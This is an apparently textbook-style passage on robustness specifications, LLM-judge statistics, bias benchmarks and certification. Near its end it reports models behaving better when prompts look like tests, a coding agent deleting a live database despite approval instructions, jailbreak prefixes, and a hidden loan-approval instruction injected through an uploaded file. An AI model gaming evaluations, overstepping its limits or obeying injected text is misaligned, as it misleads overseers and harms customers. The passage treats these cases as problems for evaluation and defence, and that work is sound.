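People who ask for a robust image classifier usually want its label to change when the thing in the picture changes, and only then. The formula for local robustness requires only that the label stay the same within a ball of radius ε around an image. This matches what people want only if every image in that ball shows the same thing and every harmless change stays inside the ball.

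The changes a model should ignore also depend on its job. In Wing's example from *Trustworthy AI*, a road system should ignore a dent in a car door, but a factory inspection system should not. Photographs of the car with and without the dent are equally far apart in both cases, so no single distance measure and radius can suit both.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The standard test of robustness on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. It assumes that such changes never alter what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that these changes sometimes do alter what people see.

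Their best network classified 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. To estimate how far larger networks and more data could raise the second figure, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. For ideal synthetic images it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches 0.48. A second fitted formula, accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × loss, converts this to an accuracy of about 90%.

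This forecast is a long extrapolation. The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest training run. Another version of their formula has a minimum loss of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%.

To test whether people do better, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. They gave each image one of the ten labels and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the original versions. On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the forecast ceiling for networks.

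Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, as when one horse came to look like a different animal. The remaining invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

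The study is small, and its participants knew the research. Their accuracy on the original images was between 85% and 89%, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. But the main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within the same limit that turned a house into a road and the sea into a mountain, and reports that such changes were "not infrequently" visible to people.

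Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction slightly overstates the score, because the team looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong. If another 500 of the images it got right were also invalid, the score would be 78.3%.

The best published score on the full test is still 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that filtering out small variations inside the trained network with that score raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks the modified network second, because an attack adapted to the filter reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) nevertheless calls it the most robust model, based on the AutoAttack figure. The modified network classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

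### Labels that stay the same for too long

If an attack changes an image of a horse into an image of a dog and the network still labels it "horse", the benchmark counts this as a success for the network. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this failure excessive invariance and show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that it can affect networks with a valid robustness certificate.

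The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations. Its pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One network had been proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. That is enough to lighten a black pixel to 0.4 and darken a white one to 0.6, so an attacker can fade parts of one digit and sketch in another.

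Tramèr and colleagues searched for such images automatically:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Among training images of other digits, slightly rotated or shifted, find the one closest to it.
3. Change the 8 towards that image as far as the radius allows.

One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a new digit if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new label. At a radius of 0.4, the results were:

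| | 100 automatic images | 50 handmade images |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
| The certified network agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

The network kept the original label for 96% of the automatically generated images, roughly as its certificate guaranteed. The proof is mathematically correct, but people would now consider many of those labels wrong.

A simple program shows how a network can be this robust and still score well on test images. If the original digits are purely black and white, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes any change of up to 0.4. A classifier that rounds first is therefore certain to be robust at this radius and loses no accuracy on the test set, but it ignores anything drawn in grey. Tramèr and colleagues found a related feature in MNIST, where the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to predict whether a digit is an 8. This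 presumably wouldn't work for handwriting in general. Measuring test accuracy can't reveal such shortcuts, because the test images come from the same clean, uniform collection as the training images.

Training for robustness made this problem worse. Some images were altered by at most 0.3 in ways that changed people's answers. An ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of them, and a network trained against attacks at that radius gave it for none. Even training at radii below 0.1 increased the number of such errors. The researchers improved agreement with people by also training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, but for large radii these networks still did worse than the ordinary one.

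No network for natural photographs is robust at radii comparable to those achieved on digits, which are an unusually simple case, but the geometry suggests that such a network would face the same conflict. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moved the image a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original. They then added random noise of exactly the same size to the original, and it had no visible effect. Any ball around the original that includes the noisy image also includes the pineapple. For a distant stop sign that covers only 10 by 10 pixels, the problem starts at a smaller distance. The sign consists of 300 colour values, and erasing it changes each by at most 1, so the picture without the sign is at most √300 ≈ 17 away. A classifier that was robust at that radius and recognised the sign in the original would also have to label the picture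 without it as a stop sign.

Most attacks look for a small change that alters the label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the reverse, large changes that don't alter the label, and calls it an open question whether training against small changes helps with these.

### Regions that are too small or the wrong shape

The CIFAR-10 ball includes some pictures of the wrong animal but leaves out many changes that nobody would think important. Darkening a photograph by 10% lowers a pixel value of 200 by 20 levels, well beyond the limit of 8. A shift in hue can move a pixel even further. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which shifts of hue and saturation, with brightness unchanged, cut the accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. A robustness certificate at 8/255 covers neither change. A ball large enough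 to include them would also include many more pictures of other things.

One benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe specifies camera movements instead. Its networks sort indoor objects into 20 categories, using images rendered from a detailed 3D scan of a room. The verifier must prove that the label stays the same while the camera moves forwards or backwards, or turns. This is much closer to what a robot's owner would want, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees.

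A robot travelling at one metre per second covers 0.00001 metres in 10 millionths of a second. If each proof covers that distance in both directions, covering a whole metre would take 50,000 proofs, each from a different starting position, which might be feasible for movement along a single line. Covering every combination of position within one metre and angle within one degree would take 100 million proofs, even if each proof could handle both movements at once.

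The movements are probably so small because the benchmark represents each one as a set of ranges, giving the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The verifier has to consider every combination of values in these ranges. Once the edge of a white cupboard crosses a pixel that showed a dark wall, that pixel's range runs from dark to white. After a few centimetres of movement, the ranges would allow many pictures that no camera in the room could take, including some of other objects.

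A benchmark for text has a similar problem. Its networks classify sentences, for instance to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. Kaulen and colleagues describe how its designers built the regions:

1. Take a sentence and generate variants meant to have the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
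2. Convert each variant into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that every point in the box gets the right label.

Most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with "Are you a robot?" at (0.2, 0.9) and "Am I talking to a machine?" at (0.8, 0.3). The box would also contain (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.9). Either point might correspond to no sentence, or to one that should get a different label, such as "Do you like robots?" With 30 numbers, the box has about a billion corners, and a counterexample at one of them may be something no user could type.

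The box can also miss sentences that it should contain. Suppose the designers have n variants, a user's new wording comes from the same distribution, and the 30 numbers vary independently. Each number for the new wording then has probability (n − 1)/(n + 1) of falling between the lowest and highest known values, so the wording falls inside the box with probability ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^30. This is 5% for 20 variants and 55% for 100. The numbers in real embeddings are not independent, but designers could measure the share by asking people for new wordings and counting how many fall inside the box. Without that figure, a proof about the box is weak evidence about what happens when users talk to the chatbot.

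### Changes with a meaning

*Trustworthy AI* recommends semantic perturbations, such as rotating or darkening an image, over arbitrary changes to pixels. Semantic perturbations are often easy to write as formulas. For example, darkening an image x by up to 40% gives the set of images (1 − t)x with t between 0 and 0.4. Only t varies, however many pixels the image has.

The specification is trustworthy only if the label should stay the same over the whole range. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a change of hue that doesn't matter for a car can turn a green traffic light red. The formula also has to resemble the real change. Multiplying every pixel by 0.6 doesn't reproduce a street at night, which has headlights, reflections and more camera noise. A manufacturer can check this by photographing the same signs at noon and after dark, then measuring how closely the noon photos, darkened by the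 formula, match the night photos.

When no formula describes a change to the input, a network can learn the change from examples. One competition benchmark covers digits that lean to one side. A generating network produces each leaning digit from an upright one and a point in a small region of its internal space, and a second network sets the centre of that region. Anyone relying on the proof therefore has to trust both networks to produce the kinds of leaning digits that people write.

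Even a good list of changes is incomplete. A classifier could have separate proofs of robustness to rotation, darkening and changes in hue and still fail on a sign that is dark, tilted and half covered by snow.

### Asking people

A specification can also refer to human judgement directly, by requiring the label to stay the same as long as people see the same thing. Bartoldson and colleagues propose a modest version, in which people identify the invalid images and the benchmark leaves them out.

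For robustness, it is better to ask people what an image shows, as the studies of digits and CIFAR-10 images did, than how modified it looks. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for studies with human participants, has each participant rate how heavily modified 106 images look. The set mixes real and attacked images, and six extra items check whether the participant is paying attention. This is a sensible way to test whether an attack is noticeable, but a noticeable change needn't alter the label. For example, drivers should still stop at a stop sign with visible graffiti. People's answers are most useful if the participants are independent of the researchers, see the images under realistic conditions, and mostly agree with one another.

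People can judge only a finite number of images, whereas a proof needs a rule for every image in a region. One idea is to find a distance that matches human judgement, so that any two images with the same label are closer together than any two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given the distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, we could correctly classify any new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) reach a similar limit for certification, because proving that a stable label is also correct would require the true label at the moment of use.

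This result rules out a perfect distance, but an imperfect one may be good enough. A proof that a classifier isn't too sensitive only needs a region that excludes every image people would label differently. The region can leave out many harmless changes and still support a true but limited claim. Checking whether the classifier is too insensitive requires a separate test, with pairs of similar images that people label differently. For road signs, a pair could be a photograph of a stop sign and a copy edited to show a speed limit sign instead.

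### Rules about named concepts

A third approach is to state the requirement in terms of what the image contains, without using distances. For the road system, the rule might be "if there is a car, report a car, whether or not it has a dent". For the factory, it might be "reject the car if and only if there is a dent". These rules directly express how the two jobs differ, and the factory rule also requires the answer to change when a dent is added or removed.

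A verifier works with pixel values, so a word like "dent" has to be connected to them, usually by training another network to detect dents. The proof is then about the agreement between two networks. Suppose the rule is "if the detector finds an octagonal sign, the classifier must answer 'stop sign'", and the detector finds 95% of the octagonal signs that people see. Even a proof for every possible image would not guarantee the classifier's answers on the other 5%. If graffiti makes the detector miss a stop sign and the classifier mislabel it, the rule still holds, because its condition is false. An attacker could also target the detector instead of the classifier.

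Before relying on such a proof, a manufacturer would have to compare the detector's results with human judgement on images from the place of use, including attacked images, and report how often the rule's condition is met. Two networks trained on the same photographs may well make the same mistakes, so the detector should be trained on different data if possible. Checking is easier in the factory, where an inspector can measure a dent with a gauge instead of relying on a network to detect it.

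## Measuring properties of language models

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers questions about loans. The chatbot runs on a language model, which writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The lender specifies that no answer may discourage customers from applying because of their group.

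The earlier methods don't carry over directly to language models, because customers can type anything. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens at roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. There is also no obvious way to define a radius around a sentence, because changing "can" to "can't" reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

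A language model can also give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. If 1% of its answers to a question violate the specification, a tester who asks once will probably see no violation, but one who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

The third is that a computer can't check the specification by comparing two labels. "You may want to wait until your income is steadier" could be sensible advice or discouragement, depending on the customer and on what the chatbot tells others. Someone has to read the answer and decide, but people are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model, known as a judge.

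### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Say the judge reads 10,000 answers and flags 8% of them. To find out how often it is wrong, people label a separate set of answers, the calibration set, and compare their labels with the judge's. Suppose it catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless answers (its specificity). Some flags are then correct and others are false alarms:

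flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.03/0.85 ≈ 3.5%

The formula dates from 1978 and comes from medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models. The result is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. If the judge clears 93% of harmless answers instead of 95%, the estimate falls to 0.01/0.83 ≈ 1.2%:

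| Out of 10,000 answers | Judge clears 95% | Judge clears 93% |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 353 | 120 |
| Violations flagged | 318 | 108 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 482 | 692 |
| Total flagged | 800 | 800 |

If it clears only 92%, the estimate is zero, because the judge would flag 8% of the answers even if none broke the specification.

The lender knows the judge's error rates only from the calibration set, so the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. For n judged answers, and a calibration set of m₀ harmless answers and m₁ violations, the standard error is approximately

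√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)

where p is the flagged rate, θ the corrected rate, s₀ the specificity and s₁ the sensitivity. With 200 answers of each kind in the calibration set, the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 7%. Over 95% of the variance comes from the middle term, so running the judge on a million more answers would hardly help. Lee and colleagues derive a better way to divide the labels, which here means about 356 harmless answers and 44 violations. This reduces the margin from 3.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

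People could instead label 400 randomly chosen answers without using a judge. If 3.5% were violations, the margin of error would be only 1.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues show that a judge helps most when the true rate is near one half. By their formula, a judge that correctly labels 90% of violations and 90% of other answers gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Serious violations are usually much rarer than 17%. A judge can still help find violations, which people then confirm.

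Another estimator, PPI++, combines the two approaches. It starts from the share of violations that people found and adjusts it by the difference between the rates at which the judge flags answers in the full set and in the labelled set. If the judge is poor, this adjustment gets little weight. PPI++ requires the labelled answers to resemble the rest, whereas the 1978 formula allows the share of violations to differ between the two sets, as long as the judge's error rates are the same.

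Those error rates may well change if the lender switches to another chatbot, for example because the new one writes in a style that the judge tends to flag. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration set for two models can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose chatbot A's true violation rate is 3.5% and chatbot B's is 2%, but the judge clears 95% of A's harmless answers and only 93% of B's. It then flags 8.0% of A's answers and 8.7% of B's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on A gives 3.5% for A and 4.3% for B, so the safer chatbot looks worse.

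Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data, on biology questions from a standard benchmark. A judge's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, is 0 if the judge guesses and 1 if it is perfect. For one of the two judges, this value was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A lender comparing chatbots should therefore label some answers from each.

### What the judge is compared with

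The correction treats the human labels as the truth. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) assesses model judges using the measurement theory that Jacobs and Wallach applied to fairness. It questions four common assumptions about these judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. The usual evidence for the first is that judges' scores correlate with human scores, but this is weak evidence if the human scores are themselves inconsistent.

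Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to validate judges. The original raters scored the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries at a time. Later papers gave their judges different definitions of fluency, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or showed them one summary at a time. One prompt defined the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Such papers treat agreement between two somewhat different measurements as validation. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite research in which judges applied a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, or mixed up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

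The lender can still use a judge despite these problems, but should check it more carefully. It could write a definition of "discourage", with examples of answers that do and don't count, and give the same text to the people and the judge. It should also have two people label each calibration answer independently. If they disagree on 10% of the answers, the difference between 3.5% and 1.2% depends more on whose labels the lender uses than on the chatbot.

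### Questions that come in clusters

Test questions for language models often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage or several phrasings of one question. The answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, so each adds less information than an independent answer would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects for this with the clustered standard error

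√[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers from the same cluster. If answers in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

For clusters of equal size k, a shortcut is to multiply the variance by the design effect, 1 + ρ(k − 1), where ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same cluster. Suppose people read 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, from 200 questions in five phrasings each, and find violations in 8%. Treating the answers as independent gives a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the margin is 2.9 points, the same as for 333 independent answers. Asking the same 200 questions more times would give a precise figure for those questions,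 but it would not make them more representative of what customers ask.

The clustered formula tends to underestimate the standard error when there are too few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values in models' answers, cites a usual minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

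### Right every time

Averages can also hide inconsistency between the answers in a cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The main score for a family is the probability that 16 answers, four drawn at random from the six for each question, are all correct.

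Even rare errors lower this score sharply. If a model gets all six answers right on three of a family's four questions and five out of six on the fourth, it is right 96% of the time. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question avoid the wrong one, so the family's score is one third.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%, with a high of 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because errors are concentrated on particular questions, which are often hard to predict from the others in the family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the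 18 models failed on the same question, while there were few errors on the other three. A tester who tried only one of those three would have reported no problem.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the results don't show how often current models fail easy questions in general. A language model also graded the answers. When another model reviewed the answers marked wrong, it judged only 3% of them possibly correct, but this review did not cover answers marked right, so it would have missed any wrong answers that the grader accepted.

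The scores also depend on how a model is run. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the model was given less computation for reasoning before each answer. A company that tests a model at the high reasoning setting but deploys it at the low one to save money has not tested the system it deploys.

### Changing only the group

The test for causal fairness runs a model twice, changing only the applicant's group. But a language model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the group. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is poor evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

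One proposed method tests whether a model responds to an attribute, such as a patient's gender or writing style, by comparing each edit that changes the attribute with a paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens. An earlier study had reported that both attributes affected treatment advice, but when it was reanalysed with this method, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. About six would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The same method did find a clear gender bias on a different task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

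The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose changing the group alters the chatbot's advice for 15 customers in 100, and paraphrasing alters it for 14. If paraphrasing makes the advice more discouraging for seven customers and more encouraging for seven others, but changing the group makes it more discouraging for 14 and more encouraging for one, the chatbot is biased even though the totals are almost equal. Yang and colleagues use a regression to detect such one-sided effects.

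A chatbot that passes this comparison may still violate causal fairness as originally defined, since its advice changes with the group. The comparison shows that the lender's main problem is a lack of robustness to wording, which removing references to gender from the prompts would not fix.

### Whether bias tests measure bias

Developers usually rely on published benchmarks instead of writing their own tests. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some of their questions from conveniently available data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical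 tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. The paper's eight recommendations include defining the phenomenon precisely, sampling questions that represent it, and checking whether models' errors come from unrelated problems, such as trouble with the required answer format.

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, generally ranked models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often didn't. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, some correlations between benchmarks of the same concept were close to zero or negative.

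BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark, and often the only one that companies report when they release a model. One of its questions describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. A new model could therefore score higher on BBQ just by reasoning better.

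In another benchmark, models use attributes including race and gender to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and the parity gap is calculated from their predictions. A model whose predictions reflect real income inequality more accurately may get a worse score, for the same reason that a perfect predictor of repayment violates parity when groups repay at different rates.

The scoring method also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two that used a model as judge tended to rank models similarly even if they were meant to measure different things. Using a model judge for both benchmarks predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. Agreement between two safety scores is therefore weaker evidence when both come from model judges.

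Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove the safety benchmarks are badly made. Bias may consist of several unrelated problems, and a model can have one without the others, so a good score on one bias benchmark is little reason to expect a good score on another.

A more direct check compares benchmark scores with bias in ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three common tests for gender bias about occupations with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for people learning English. The model that scored as least biased on the common tests was the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance. The study covers only one kind of bias, but its result fits earlier findings. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) reviews research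 that found little or no correlation between some bias measures and harm in applications.

Van der Wal and colleagues still see a use for measuring bias inside a model, because nobody can test every future application. Knowing about an internal bias could help developers anticipate problems in a new application. The researchers add that developers would then have to test whether those problems occur. The lender already knows its application, so the best test questions are the ones its customers ask about loans.

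### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Verifiers that analyse a network's weights don't scale to large language models, and the weights of many leading models are secret. Certificates for these models therefore mostly come from sampling. For bias, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a set of prompts that are identical except for the group they mention.
2. Draw a random prefix from a chosen distribution and put it in front of every prompt in the set.
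3. Run the model on each prompt, and let a bias detector decide whether the answers treat the groups differently.
4. Repeat with new prefixes, count the unbiased results, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact binomial interval that randomized smoothing also uses.

If 500 random prefixes produce no biased result, the 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased result runs from 99.3% to 100%. As with smoothing, the guarantee applies to models of any size or design, but it covers only the bias that the detector flags. If the detector flags only half of the biased results, the upper limit on their true rate rises from 0.7% to 1.5%.

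The guarantee also covers only the chosen distribution of prefixes. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues used three kinds: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safety training), and slightly altered jailbreaks. A certificate for random tokens doesn't cover jailbreaks, which brought out far more biased behaviour. Even the jailbreak certificates describe average behaviour, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who has found one prefix that works. Each certificate also applies only to the fixed set of prompts that follow the prefix, so it doesn't cover a customer who asks a different question.

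Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for describing such distributions, including conversations with several turns and road scenes for models that read images. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees available for real systems, because an attacker can always find some failure among so many possible prompts. They found, with 95% confidence, that the small model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. Such a result is easier to use than a favourable one, because a high failure rate on a single realistic distribution is enough to rule out a deployment, whereas a low rate doesn't rule out failures on other distributions.

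Some certificates cover every input in a set. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, adapts randomized smoothing to certify that a model's prediction stays the same under changes such as replacing words with synonyms. If each of 20 words in a sentence has four synonyms, the set contains about 95 trillion versions of the sentence. But it doesn't include rewrites that change the sentence's structure.

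### Prompts that look like tests

A language model's answers can depend on anything in the prompt, including signs that the prompt is part of a test, such as an unusually neat moral dilemma or a fictional company with a generic name. When models write out their reasoning before answering, the text sometimes includes a statement that the situation looks like a test. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

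Suppose a chatbot treats 90% of test prompts as tests, but treats only 5% of customers' prompts that way. It violates the specification in 1% of its answers when it treats a prompt as a test, and in 10% when it doesn't. The violation rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% in the test and 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55% in use. A larger test would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.9%. Certificates have the same weakness, because they hold only if the model treats a sampled prompt the same way in the test as in use.

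Here testing itself causes the difference, whereas in an ordinary distribution shift the population changes for reasons unrelated to the audit. A tester who writes more extreme scenarios to provoke rare violations may make the prompts look even more like tests.

The lender could compare the answers in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. However, the model's written reasoning may leave out some of what affects its answer, and the prompts that look most artificial may also be harder or easier. An experiment would be more informative: the lender could take real customer prompts, add a sentence to half of them stating that the conversation is a test, and add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the other half. A difference in violation rates would show that the model responds to the cue. If there were no difference, the model might still respond to subtler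 cues.

The most direct evidence comes from customers' actual conversations. If people label a random sample of these, with the customers' permission, the estimated violation rate applies to real use even if the model behaves differently on test prompts. But any violations in the sample have already reached customers.

### Agents

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, send messages or change records. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Benchmark Islands* that trustworthiness is a property of the whole deployed system, including the model's weights, its instructions, its tools and the safeguards around it. If the lender lets its chatbot edit customers' applications, its earlier tests don't cover the new system, even though the weights are the same.

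Tools also bring in text that neither the lender nor the customer wrote. An applicant could upload a bank statement with a hidden instruction to approve the loan, and an agent that reads the file might follow it. The distribution of test inputs therefore has to include documents from attackers as well as questions from customers. Qi and colleagues say the general aim is to measure an agent's average behaviour over the situations it will meet in deployment, with extra weight on rare situations that could do serious damage. They think the main difficulty is choosing this distribution, and that existing benchmarks are too narrow to solve it.

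Researchers tested one agent on 24 scenarios, designed safeguards in response to its failures, and reduced its violations from four (16.7%) to one (4.2%). The 95% confidence interval for the reduced rate is wide, from 0.1% to 21%. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers applied the same safeguards to 13 systems from seven model families, using 100 scenarios, and all 13 improved even though nobody had tuned the safeguards to each model.

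Some properties of agents are easier to guarantee than properties of the underlying model. Qi and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a live database with the records of over a thousand users, despite instructions to get human approval before making any changes. No number of test conversations could prove that a model will always follow such an instruction. But if the database software rejects every deletion that lacks a person's approval, the agent can't delete records on its own, whatever text the model produces. Engineers can verify that rule with the usual methods for M ⊨ P, because the program that enforces it is conventional software.
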